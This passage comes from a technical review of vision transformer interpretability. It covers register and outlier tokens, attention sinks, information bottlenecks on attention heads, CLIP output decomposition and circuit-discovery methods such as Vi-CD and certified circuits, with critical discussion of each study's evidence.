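They conclude that register features are about 150 times more important for a stable representation than outlier features. This is hard to accept as a claim about features, because removing the least active register features did nearly as much damage as removing the most active ones (right-hand column).

This may be because the autoencoders allow only six active features per token. If "least active" covers only features with nonzero activation, the top five and the bottom five share at least four features. If it includes features that are already at zero, removing them changes nothing, and the damage must come from another step. The experiment replaces each token with the autoencoder's approximation, which for registers has a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the original. Repeating the experiment without removing any features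 would show how much of the 48% comes from this replacement.

Poor approximation cannot fully explain the damage, because the outlier autoencoder was about as inaccurate and did almost no harm. The registers seem to matter more in these models. When Varma and colleagues replaced whole registers with their average values, one replacement lowered similarity by about 0.01 and two lowered it by about 0.50. Beyond that threshold, the same five features became the most active for every image. They conclude that the damage depends mainly on how much of the register system fails, not on what the removed features mean. This fits a general stabilising role better than the claim that registers matter because they hold high-level concepts.

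A simpler possible explanation for the small effect for outliers is that DINOv2-small may not have any. Darcet and colleagues had found none in this model. Varma and colleagues selected the top 2.37% of tokens by length, the proportion that Darcet and colleagues had measured in the largest model, but this method selects tokens whether or not they are unusual. The study also covers only one layer, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for other layers or model sizes.

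### Which models have outliers

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the original tests on a wider range of models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (March 2026). They also found no true outliers in DINOv2-small. Its highest-norm tokens did not occur more often at redundant patches and were barely better than ordinary tokens for classification.

The table shows probe accuracy in percent, first for ordinary tokens and then for the longest 2%. Swin and PVT are hierarchical vision transformers, which process the image at several resolutions.

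| Model | Naming the ImageNet class | Naming the token's position |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 50.0 / 68.3 | 45.5 / 7.6 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2 / 69.5 | 6.8 / 8.2 |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2 / 79.0 | 7.5 / 7.1 |
| DINOv2-small | 55.6 / 57.0 | 28.1 / 19.2 |
| Swin-S | 74.1 / 76.2 | 19.4 / 13.4 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 / 63.5 | 37.8 / 100.0 |

Size alone does not determine whether a model has outliers. OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M both have them, though they are far smaller than the DINOv2 models in which Darcet and colleagues found outliers. The vectors in OpenCLIP-B are also longer than those in the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Darcet and colleagues had already seen outliers in Base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT3 models, and suspected that the training method plays a part.

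The loss of local content is also less uniform than the original study suggested. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, even ordinary tokens contain little information about their position, so outliers have little of it to lose. In OpenCLIP-B, predictions from outliers gave the exact position slightly more often than those from ordinary tokens, although their average error was larger. The loss is clearer in the pixel test, where reconstruction from outliers was considerably worse in both models. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the richer local content of DINOv2 to its training objective for hidden patches.

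The hierarchical models do not follow this pattern. In PVT-b2, a probe predicted the positions of the long tokens perfectly, but these tokens were worse for classification. The perfect score would be expected if long tokens always formed in the same place, because the probe would then only need to recognise that a token was long.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that a token can attract a lot of attention without having a long vector, whereas the original study treated the two properties as one. In their maps of DINOv2-L, a bright spot in the attention did not appear in the vector lengths. Researchers who identify outliers by attention may therefore be studying different tokens from those who identify them by length.

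They also tested whether registers add useful information for classification. For DINOv2-Base, a classifier that used the CLS token and the average patch token reached 85.07% accuracy, and adding the registers gave 84.92%. The CLS token and the patches seem to already contain any global information that the registers hold.

### Why a network might need them

Several groups proposed explanations in 2026. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) blame the training signal. A label such as "terrier" applies to the whole image and doesn't indicate which patches show the dog. Since attention connects all patches, the network can spread information about the dog into the background, which usually has more patches, and collect it there. Shi, Yu and Yang call this lazy aggregation and regard long vectors as a late symptom of it.

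Their measure is the percentage of images in which the patch token most similar to the CLS token lies inside a box around the object. A supervised ViT scored 42.7%, against 68.4% for a convolutional network. Training with registers removed the long vectors, but the score stayed low at 41.5%. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model raised its score from 50.1% to 59.8%, though classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

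These results show that registers leave lazy aggregation unsolved, but not that lazy aggregation causes outliers. DINO also has a low score (45.3%) but no outliers, so lazy aggregation is not sufficient to produce them. Shi and colleagues found that the score was low from the start of training and barely changed, whereas outliers in DINOv2 appeared a third of the way through. Their remedy, which builds the CLS token from selected patches, improved the score and removed the outliers. That is consistent with a causal link, but changing how the CLS token collects information could affect the score and the outliers separately.

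*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a head cannot attend to nothing, because its attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a head detects wheels and the picture shows a cat. If the head puts 90% of its attention on a token with a value near zero and 10% on ordinary tokens, its output is at most about a tenth of its usual size. A token that many others attend to is called an attention sink, and in this case it effectively switches the head off.

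A sink can also do the opposite and broadcast a message. If its value is of normal size and every token attends to it, every token receives nearly the same vector. The two cases look identical in an attention map. Fesser and colleagues distinguish them by the size of the sink's value and by whether the head's outputs for different tokens are all multiples of a single vector.

They found both kinds in DINOv2-giant. Off switches were concentrated in the early and middle layers and had values less than a fifth of the usual size. Broadcasts were concentrated in the deeper layers. The CLS token was the main sink in early layers, and patches were the main sinks in later ones. In the version with registers, most register sinks were off switches and a smaller group were broadcasts.

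Fesser and colleagues then intervened on the sinks. Setting an off switch's value to zero had little effect, but giving it an ordinary value, or preventing tokens from attending to it, disrupted the final patch tokens. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution also disrupted them. Replacing a broadcaster's value with another sink's did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary value, which suggests that different sinks broadcast much of the same information.

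This account fits the finding that the outliers are nearly invisible in OpenCLIP's value vectors, and it could explain why accuracy dropped 20% when Jiang and colleagues silenced the register neurons. Without a sink, heads that should have stayed inactive would add unwanted content to every token, even if no stored information had been lost. A probe could still find the image's class in a sink token, because that token attends to the rest of the image. The evidence that sinks act as off switches for heads is now better than the evidence that they store information, though the broadcasting sinks mean both could be partly true.

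*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues from research on language models that outliers also rescale the rest of a vector through normalisation, and that this helps training. If one added component makes a token ten times as long, the next normalisation shrinks everything else in the token to roughly a tenth. This could be how an outlier's local content stops being used in a vision transformer, but nobody has shown that it is. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) similarly describes outlier patches as implicit biases, because their activations vary little between images.

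If heads mainly need a way to switch off, the architecture could provide one directly. Fesser and colleagues added gates that scale down a head's output. This eliminated the off-switch sinks but increased the number of broadcasting sinks. Adding a separate pathway for shared information reduced the broadcasting sinks, and using both the gates and the pathway gave the best results of the tested variants on tasks that need detailed local features.

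### What routes information there, and when

The register neurons explain how a token becomes long, but not why they activate at one patch of sky but not the next. Since MLP blocks work on one token at a time, whatever triggers the neurons must already be in the token. It could come from the patch's pixels, its position vector, or what earlier attention heads added. Jiang and colleagues did not examine attention layers or position vectors. The stripes in DINOv2 suggest that position matters. Ro and colleagues' shifted crops change position and surroundings together.

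Those crops could help to separate the causes, because they contain pairs of patches with identical pixels where only one becomes an outlier. Researchers could use activation patching to copy the position vector, or the output of a single early head, from one crop to the other and record whether the register neurons switch on. Varma and colleagues propose a similar search that would trace changes in texture through heads and MLP blocks to the outliers or registers. Any such circuit may differ between models, because the outliers form at different depths. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) shows that they emerge only in the last few layers of SigLIP2-B, another model trained on images and text.

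It is also unclear when the circuit forms during training. Darcet and colleagues first saw long vectors in the largest DINOv2 a third of the way through training, but the register neurons could have developed earlier. Varma and colleagues suggest starting with public checkpoints from a small DINO model at epochs 100 and 300. That model is a poor choice for studying outliers, since both Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues found none in DINO. Varma and colleagues also suggest saving checkpoints while training a DINOv2, which is more promising if the model is large enough to develop outliers. Researchers could then check whether the neurons, the long vectors and the attention sinks appear together or one after another.

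## How much information patches exchange

Joseph asked how local information in the patches reaches global tokens such as the CLS token. Attention weights do not show how much information a head adds to the token that receives it. Murphy measured that amount by training vision transformers with a penalty on every message from an attention head.

### A bottleneck after every head

Murphy used ViT-Tiny, a model with 12 layers, three attention heads per layer and tokens of 192 entries. Murphy inserted a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads. It handles the head's update for each patch, a vector of 64 numbers, in three steps:

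1. An encoder, which is a small network, converts the update into a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ in each dimension.
2. The model draws a random vector $z$, the message, from this distribution.
3. A decoder converts the message back into an update, and the layer adds it to the residual stream as usual.

The randomness makes the information measurable. A single real number could in principle encode a whole image in its decimal places if there were no noise. Noise makes two messages distinguishable only to the extent that their bell curves don't overlap.

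Training then minimises the usual classification loss plus a charge for information:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta \sum_{\text{layers, heads, patches}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the update, $q(z \mid \Delta)$ is the bell curve the encoder produces for it, and $p(z)$ is a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL divergence measures how far the first curve is from the second. In one dimension it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is zero if the encoder outputs the standard curve, and a head whose encoder does this for every patch transmits pure noise. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the divergence in the training loss. When $\beta$ is high, a head learns to send anything other than noise only where this reduces the classification loss by more than the penalty it adds.

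The unit is the nat, which is defined like the bit but with natural logarithms instead of base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a yes/no answer holds about 0.69 nats when yes and no are equally likely.

The KL term is an upper limit on the information sent, because its average over all updates splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(\Delta; z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

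The first part, the mutual information, is how much the message reveals about the update. The second compares the overall distribution of messages with the standard curve and can't be negative, so the charge can exceed the mutual information. Suppose a head sends a mean of +1 to half of the patches and −1 to the other half, with a spread of 1. The charge is 0.5 nats per patch, but each message conveys only about 0.34 nats because the curves for the two halves overlap. The charge can also overstate the exchange between patches because each patch attends to itself too, so some of the information in its update may be its own.

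### What the exchange is worth

Murphy trained the models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Without its attention blocks, ViT-Tiny processes each patch in isolation and combines the patches only at the end. It still classified 69.2% of the validation images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified model.

The first bits that patches exchange improve accuracy the most. Exchanging about one nat for every ten patches, or 28 bits for a whole image, raises accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and exchanging about one nat per patch adds roughly 2 more. Over much of the range, accuracy grows with the logarithm of the information, so at this rate each further point takes about three times as much information as the one before. Even with $\beta$ at zero, the models stayed about a point below the unmodified ViT, which suggests that the bottlenecks themselves slightly reduce accuracy.

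The classifier works on the average of all patch tokens, so each patch contributes its own class scores to the result. Murphy measured how many classes the patches of one image are split between with the inverse Simpson index, $1/\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the fraction of patches whose top class is $c$. If the top class is "terrier" for half of the patches and "fence" for the other half, the index is 2. If it is "terrier" for 90% of them, the index is 1.2. Without attention, the index often exceeded 50 in a task with only 100 classes.

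The patches' predictions vary widely, but their average gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, probably because some of the scores are so large. Without attention, the scores of different patches in one image spanned a range of 100 or more. If ten of the 196 patches each add 100 to the score for "terrier", the average rises by about 5, which multiplies the odds of that class by roughly 150. The other patches can favor different classes without much effect on the result. As $\beta$ falls, the patches' predictions become more similar and their scores less extreme.

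For most images, the models with and without attention gave similar class probabilities. The gain from exchange therefore comes from a minority of pictures.

### The first messages

Most heads are inactive when $\beta$, the penalty on information, is high. Murphy counted a head as active if at least one patch in the validation set received more than 0.01 nats from it. One head was active at $\beta = 10$, four at $\beta = 4$, 14 at $\beta = 1$ and all 36 at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 10$, 99% of patches received less than half a nat.

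The single active head is in the last layer, and its message has effectively one dimension, so each patch receives a positive or negative number. The patches with strongly negative numbers looked like parts of a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 random patches and pasted copies of each into 4, 16 or 64 other places in its image. The patch itself stayed the same, but the head's message to it became more negative with each increase in the number of copies. One of the four heads at $\beta = 4$ also responded to copies, and another showed no consistent effect.

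Models trained from two other random seeds also had a repetition head at $\beta = 10$. Signalling that a patch recurs elsewhere takes little information, and a patch processed in isolation cannot obtain that signal. The signal might also be relevant to outlier tokens, which tend to form on patches that resemble their neighbours, but nobody has tested whether a repetition head helps trigger them.

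This is the best-understood part of the exchange, but most of the nine points of accuracy depend on patches exchanging much more information. Murphy found few strong matches between the four heads at $\beta = 4$ and the 14 at $\beta = 1$. No one yet knows what the additional heads send.

The results also may not describe existing models. ViT-Tiny is small, and the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes requires finer distinctions, for which exchange may matter more. The 69.2% baseline also depends on averaging the patches, one of the two standard designs that Shi and colleagues describe. The other uses a CLS token, and without attention a model of that design would score 1% on 100 equally common classes. It needs attention even to gather information from the patches, so the amount of information it uses attention to move would not be comparable with Murphy's figures.

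Retraining is the most serious limitation. Murphy chose to retrain because adding a bottleneck to a finished model disturbs it in ways it never encountered in training. But a network trained with a penalty on communication may adopt mechanisms that an ordinary network does not need. Researchers could check this by running the copy-and-paste test, which changes only the image, on a finished DINOv2 and recording which heads' outputs change.

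### Adding up the output of a finished CLIP model

Researchers can also take a finished model and divide its output among the parts that produced it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for OpenCLIP. They split each head's contribution to the CLS token further, into a sum over the tokens it attends to. The image embedding is then

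$$M(I) = P z^{0}_{\text{CLS}} + \sum_{\ell,h,i} c_{i,\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} P\,m^{\ell}_{\text{CLS}}, \qquad c_{i,\ell,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\,W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\,z_i^{\ell-1}$$

Here $z_i^{\ell-1}$ is token $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$, $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to it in head $h$, and $W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$ is the matrix that head applies to it. $m^{\ell}_{\text{CLS}}$ is the MLP block's output for the CLS token, and $P$ maps everything into the space that CLIP's images and texts share. Layer normalisation needs a separate correction. Summing $c$ over tokens gives one head's contribution, and summing it over layers and heads gives one image position's contribution.

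Gandelsman and colleagues replaced terms with their averages over ImageNet to find out which ones matter. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, for example from 75.3% to 74.1% in the Large model. Replacing the attention terms also made little difference, except in the last four layers.

Since the contributions lie in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, the researchers could label each head with words. Their algorithm selects the description that accounts for the most variation in a head's output, removes that description's direction, and repeats. One head in the Large model matched descriptions of numbers and counts, another matched colours, and a third matched letters. On Waterbirds, a dataset where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, removing the heads associated with the background raised accuracy for the worst-affected group from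 48% to 73%. This is evidence that the direct terms correspond to something the model uses.

But the formula covers only the last step of each route. If a patch takes in information from another token in layer 3 and the CLS token attends to that patch in layer 11, the formula attributes the contribution only to the layer 11 head and the patch. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the early attention terms with their averages but left the inputs to later layers intact. The small loss of accuracy therefore shows that early layers contribute little directly to the output, but later layers may still depend on them. They acknowledge that they ignore these indirect effects.

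The same three researchers followed some of the missing routes in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024). A neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector $w$ to token $i$, scaled by its activation $p_i$. Later heads then carry part of this to the CLS token:

$$\phi = \sum_{\ell' > \ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{\ell',h}\,w\big)$$

These second-order effects are substantial. When the researchers averaged them out for all the neurons in layer 9 of a CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy was 29.6%. When they instead averaged the neurons' activations and let the later layers recompute, accuracy was 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which other components make up for the loss. Part of the difference may instead arise because the first intervention combines an altered contribution with later layers that still respond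 to the original one, which never happens when the model runs normally.

The second-order formula still treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses any influence a neuron has on where later heads attend. It also leaves out routes through later MLP blocks. Each additional step multiplies the number of routes, so other researchers trace only the connections that matter for a particular decision.

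The sum is also difficult to extend to other models. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that it does not apply directly to vision transformers that restrict attention to windows or grids. In models with registers, some terms belong to tokens that have no position in the image. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the global output of these models may no longer correspond to the local patches.

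### Why one patch attends to another

Before a head can move information, its queries and keys determine which tokens it takes the information from. The score between a receiving token $x_i$ and a source token $x_j$ depends on a single matrix, $W_q^\top W_k$. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, split this matrix by singular value decomposition into separate modes:

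$$x_i^\top W_q^\top W_k\, x_j = \sum_n (x_i^\top u_n)\,\sigma_n\,(v_n^\top x_j)$$

Each mode pairs a direction $u_n$ in the receiving token with a direction $v_n$ in the source. If $u_n$ represents wheels and $v_n$ represents road surface, the mode makes wheel patches attend to road patches. Tokens attend to others like themselves when the two directions are nearly the same, and to different ones when the directions are unrelated or opposed.

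Pan and colleagues measured this similarity in 16 vision transformers. It was high in the early layers and mostly fell with depth. On pictures with one odd object among many similar ones, patches in the early layers of most models attended mainly to objects of their own kind. In deeper layers, they attended more to the background and to different objects. In several models, including the DINO models, attention to similar tokens rose again in the last few layers. The training objective seems to matter, because one model that had learned to reconstruct hidden patches lost this late increase after fine-tuning on classification.

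*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) found a similar order in models that judge whether objects are the same or different. Tokens first attend to tokens in their own object and later to those in another, and global heads take over from local ones around layer 6.

A head that groups patches by object needs some signal of which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this signal with a probe that multiplies two tokens through a learned matrix, much as attention does. On DINOv2-Large, the probe correctly judged whether two patches belonged to the same object 90.2% of the time, though always answering "different" would score 72.6%. The best layers of a supervised model and of CLIP reached 84.2% and 82.9%, and a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches reached 76.3%. The probe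 also did better than one that predicts each patch's object class and compares the predictions, so class labels alone don't account for the result. Li and colleagues report that removing the signal harms performance on other tasks, which is better evidence that the model uses it than the probe's accuracy is.

In January 2026, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* distinguished what a patch shows from where it is. The method averages the token at each position over 5,000 images, subtracts the overall mean to get the positional part, and treats the remainder as content. It then calculates how much each part contributes to every mode's attention scores. In both a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-Base, most of the score came from content paired with content or with position. DINOv2 relied more on pairs of content and position.

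The study presents this as what tokens exchange, but its method does not analyse the value vectors, which determine what a head sends. A large share of the scores may also have little influence, because adding the same amount to all of a token's scores does not change the softmax output.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tests when distant patches matter by restricting attention, at different depths, to patches one or two steps away. The restriction most harmed a model's ability to recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts when applied in the middle layers, and did less harm in the early and late ones. In Murphy's most restricted models, by contrast, the only active head was in the last layer. The tasks differ, but this is a further sign that Murphy's restriction on communication may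 change where it takes place.

### How much local information survives

Early evidence suggested that patch tokens keep their local content. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* found that even in the last layer of a ViT-H/14, tokens away from the edges were most similar to the input patches at their own positions. More specific tests in 2026 found larger losses of local content.

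Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained two sets of linear probes on the patch tokens of a supervised ViT-B/16. One set predicted whether an object boundary crosses the patch, and the other predicted the patch's distance from the camera in indoor scenes. The paper compared the results with those from a network with random weights. Higher boundary scores and lower distance errors are better.

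| Layer | Boundary score, trained | Boundary score, random | Distance error, trained | Distance error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 m | 1.20 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.88 m | 1.11 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.88 m | 1.12 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 m | 1.09 m |

By the last layer, the boundary probe did barely better on the trained network than on the random one, while the distance probe kept part of its advantage. Sanghavi's main claim, that the network computes boundaries first and distance two to three layers later, has weaker support. The distance errors at layers 5 and 8 are identical to four decimal places, and with a more flexible probe, distance was most accurate at layer 6 and boundaries at layers 6 and 7.

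Sanghavi also swapped only the distance signal between the two images in each of 20 pairs. After a swap in a middle layer, 76% of the effect was still measurable one layer later, but after an early swap less than 5% was measurable within two layers. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer. However, each layer has its own probe, so the swapped signal could persist in the residual stream but go undetected if the next layer's probe reads a different direction.

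Tokens also lose information about their position, at a rate that depends on training. In the study that separated content from position, probes could locate tokens from early layers almost perfectly in both DINOv2 and the supervised model. DINOv2 kept this information longer through the middle layers, but accuracy fell to about 20% in the deepest layers of both models. The positional part of DINOv2's tokens preserved the layout of the patch grid throughout, whereas in the supervised model it had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. DINOv2's training objective for hidden patches is a plausible reason for the difference, though the models also differ in their data and registers.

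Attention makes the CLS token and the patches more alike, according to *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026). The layer normalisation before each attention block counteracts this by bringing their similarity close to zero, so the block can still treat them differently.

Fading local content may not be the only reason late patch tokens are less useful. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) reports that deeper layers are progressively worse at locating objects, and proposes that training spreads information about the class unevenly across the patches. Attaching the CLS vector to every patch token improved segmentation and removed most of the decline in the final layers. The CLS vector is the same for every patch of an image, so it can't restore what distinguishes one patch from another. Part of what the late patch tokens lack must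 therefore be consistent information about the whole image.

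## Tracing which connections between layers a decision uses

To find a circuit, researchers trace how information moves through a model when it makes one particular decision, such as recognising a zebra. Earlier searches in vision models mostly produced sets of neurons or channels, which show which parts matter but not how information passes between them. In April 2026, *Seeing Through Circuits* introduced Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), a method that produces a set of connections instead.

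### The model as a graph

The residual stream entering a component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, and Vi-CD treats each term in that sum as a connection to keep or remove. A head in layer 2 therefore has a direct connection to the MLP block in layer 9, even though six layers lie between them.

A ViT-B has 157 senders: the embedded image, 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The receivers are the 12 MLP blocks, the final class scores and, in each layer, one attention input that all 12 heads share. The attention input of layer 1 receives only the embedded image. The attention input of each later layer receives from 13 more senders than the one before, and an MLP block also receives the output of the heads in its own layer.

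| Receiver | Connections in layer ℓ | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attention input | 1 + 13(ℓ − 1) | 870 |
| MLP block | 13ℓ | 1,014 |
| Class scores | – | 157 |
| All receivers | – | 2,041 |

The total follows from the paper's list of connection types. In language models, researchers often give every head separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, which makes 36 attention inputs per layer instead of one. Counting the same way then gives 32,491 connections, the number *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports for GPT-2 Small, a language model with as many layers and heads as ViT-B.

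The shared input makes the search about 16 times smaller, but it also loses detail, because replacing it changes the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads at once. A circuit can show that the attention block in layer 5 depends on an earlier head's output, but not which head in layer 5 uses that output, or whether it affects where that head attends or what it copies.

### Removing one connection at a time

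Vi-CD adapts ACDC, a procedure that Conmy and colleagues developed for language models. It requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the evidence for the class. The researchers took theirs from ForAug, a dataset in which software has cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs and filled the hole with plausible background. For a zebra on grass, the second picture shows only grass. They used 128 correctly classified photographs per class and searched as follows:

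1. Run the model on each photograph and on its inpainted copy, and store what every component adds to the residual stream.
2. Begin with a circuit that contains every connection.
3. Take one connection, replace what it carries with the activity from the inpainted copy, and measure how far the score for "zebra" falls.
4. If the score falls by less than a set threshold, remove the connection from the circuit and leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the connection.
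5. Go on to the next connection, with all earlier replacements still in force.

At any point in the search, component $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $r_u$ is what component $u$ adds to the residual stream, $x$ is the photograph and $\tilde{x}$ is its inpainted copy. The indicator $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Each component has to compute its output from this mixed input, or a change in layer 2 would never reach the class score.

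The main alternatives are edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variant EAP-IG, which estimate the effect of each replacement from gradients. EAP multiplies the difference between a sender's two outputs by the gradient at the receiver, and needs only a few passes through the model to score all connections together. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. Vi-CD is much slower because it has to patch every connection at least once, and the amount of computation grows with the size of the model. But it measures each effect directly and accounts for the connections already removed.

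### Accuracy with a tenth of the connections

*Seeing Through Circuits* counts a circuit as faithful if it is at most slightly less accurate on the task than the full model. On a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits classified images of their target class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections, or about 200 of the 2,041. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many for comparable accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing connections at random. Vi-CD also clearly did best on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

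Part of Vi-CD's lead over EAP and EAP-IG may come from noise in the gradients those two methods use, which researchers could correct. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that correcting them raised the faithfulness of its circuits in a supervised model from 74.2% to 94.1%. The comparison with Vi-CD does not mention a correction for EAP or EAP-IG.

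Another weakness of the accuracy figure is that it covers only images of the target class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would score 100%. As a partial check, the researchers merged the circuits of two classes in OpenCLIP. The merged circuits could tell pictures of the two classes apart without further training, which they could not do if each circuit simply favoured its own class. The researchers also searched directly for circuits that distinguish two classes. The largest share of the connections they found belonged to the circuits of both classes, so much of a "zebra circuit" may be used for recognising objects in general.

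To compare circuits, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have 200 connections each and share 150, they contain 250 distinct connections in total, so their similarity is 150/250, or 0.6. Two random circuits of that size in a ViT-B would have a similarity of about 0.05.

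Related classes had more similar circuits. In OpenCLIP, the Pembroke corgi's circuit overlapped much more with the Cardigan corgi's than with those for the revolver or the tench, a fish. The revolver's circuit was most similar to those for rifles. Differences in circuit size may distort these comparisons, because a circuit of 100 connections that lies entirely inside one of 300 gets an overlap score of only 0.33. The researchers set the removal threshold separately for each class, and in OpenCLIP the highest threshold was about twice the lowest.

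### What inpainting hides

Suppose a classifier gives a husky in the snow a score of 10, with 6 points from the dog and 4 from the snow. The inpainted copy still shows the snow, so a connection that carries only information about snow has the same content in both runs. Replacing that content changes nothing, so Vi-CD removes the connection from the circuit. The remaining circuit still scores 10 and appears to explain the whole decision, even though 4 of those points come through the removed connections, which still carry information about the snow. Setting those connections to zero instead would lower the score to 6.

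*Seeing Through Circuits* presents this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object and away from background cues. That is reasonable for explaining how the model recognises the dog, but the circuit omits a large part of the reason the model answered "husky". Picard and colleagues made a similar objection to using inpainting to test heat maps.

A misleading cue on the object itself causes the opposite problem. Cutting a freight car out of a photograph also removes its graffiti, so the circuit would include the connections that carry information about the graffiti, and nothing would mark them as a shortcut.

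Vi-CD can also miss content that barely varies between images. If outlier tokens form on the same background patches in both images, the connections that sustain them would show almost no difference. Vi-CD would leave those connections out, although Jiang and colleagues found that OpenCLIP's accuracy depends on the outliers.

### Redundancy or an unstable search?

The researchers repeated the search 20 times for each class, each time with a different sample of 128 images. The circuits from different runs had Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, so circuits of equal size shared 75% to 89% of their connections. This overlap is far above chance, but it doesn't show which circuit, if any, is the right one.

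*Seeing Through Circuits* attributes the differences to redundancy in the model. Suppose heads A and B both detect stripes and pass the result to an MLP block that needs only one of them. If Vi-CD tests A's connection first, removing it changes nothing because the block still receives the result from B. Vi-CD then has to keep B's connection. If it tests B's first, it keeps A's instead. Each resulting circuit correctly describes one way the model can do the task. The paper therefore suggests that a search samples from a range of plausible circuits.

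Alternatively, the search itself may be unstable. Some connections will have effects close to the threshold, and a different sample of images can push them across it. Each decision to remove a connection also depends on earlier removals, so one change can lead to others. The paper's appendix gives much the same explanation, citing randomness in the search and small differences that compound.

Overlap rose steadily as the researchers increased the sample from 8 images to 128. The model's redundancy does not depend on the number of images, so at least part of the disagreement must come from sampling error. Both explanations can be true, because redundancy creates near-ties between connections and sampling error can determine which one is kept.

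Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable. In both ViT-B and OpenCLIP, most connections from heads to attention inputs or MLP blocks appeared in fewer than half of the runs. This limits how much Vi-CD can help answer Joseph's question of which heads bring patch information to the CLS token.

Testing the stable connections on their own could help to separate the explanations. About 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class, presumably not counting connections that no run selected. The paper does not report how well these stable connections work without the others. If they recognised zebras as well as the complete circuits do, the varying connections would be mostly noise. If they failed while every complete circuit succeeded, the varying connections would be substitutes for one another. In that case, removing A's and B's connections together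 from the full model should impair recognition far more than removing either set alone.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

The problem also occurs with text. Other researchers, cited by Anani and colleagues, found that EAP-IG's circuits for a language model changed markedly when they paraphrased the prompts. Anani and colleagues propose a wrapper that works with any search method and keeps only the components that the method selects consistently.

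For each ImageNet class, they started with 50 images and made 1,000 random subsets, deleting each image with a probability of 0.6. They ran the search on every subset and counted how often it selected each component. They certified a component as part of the circuit if the evidence showed that the search would select it more than 95% of the time, and as outside the circuit if the evidence showed that the search would reject it more than 95% of the time. They also left undecided components out of the circuit, but without a guarantee.

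The guarantee is that a certified decision stays the same for any set of images within $r$ edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln 0.55}{\ln 0.6} \right\rfloor = 1$$

Here $\tau$ is the required level of agreement and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deletion. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, but with these settings it covers a change to only one image in 50. Vi-CD's repeated runs used new samples, which differed by much more than one image. Stronger guarantees require more data. With 1,000 images per class, Anani and colleagues certified circuits against 59 edits on ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and the circuits were still more accurate than uncertified ones.

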